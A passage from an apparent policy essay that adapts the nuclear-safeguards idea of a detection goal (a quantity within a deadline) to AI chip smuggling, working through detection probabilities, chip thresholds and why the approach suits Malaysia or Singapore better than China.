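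Regulators could set a goal for chips in the same form, such as a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of 5,000 chips within 30 days. If the chips were independent, each would need only a 0.046% chance of being detected in that time, or about one in 2,200. The same system would detect a diversion of 512 chips about 21% of the time. This would be a better target than "stop smuggling" because engineers could use it to work out how often to check, and it would make clear which losses the regulator is prepared to accept. The goal would have to allow for shared breaks, since if *b* were one half, no amount of checking could raise the chance of detection to 90%.

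Choosing the quantity is much harder for chips, because physics sets the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but no particular number of chips suddenly makes a dangerous AI system possible. If the chips were all B300s, DePue's tentative estimate of 12,000 Blackwells for one Chinese model would be more than 50 times BIS's rental threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents. The number would also need regular revision because, as Ansari points out, better methods let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips every year. And an AI chip remains useful after training one model, so a buyer gains something from every additional chip.

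The deadline carries over to chips somewhat better. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months, so an alarm after 30 days could come before a big training run finished. A warning about nuclear material gives governments time to put pressure on a state before it has a bomb, whereas BIS would mostly use the time to stop the next shipment.

Chips are also harder to account for than nuclear material. Ansari notes that they give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up. Nuclear inspectors start with a declared stock and check it, but nobody has a list of the chips already smuggled into China. By Epoch AI's central estimate, those chips total nearly 870 times BIS's rental threshold, so a promise to detect the first significant quantity would come far too late in China's case.

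The standard would fit Malaysia or Singapore much better. Both governments have cooperated with American investigators, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports, which would give inspectors a declared stock to start from. An agreement with either country could set a quantity and a deadline without China's consent, because the chips would still be in the host country when inspectors checked them.
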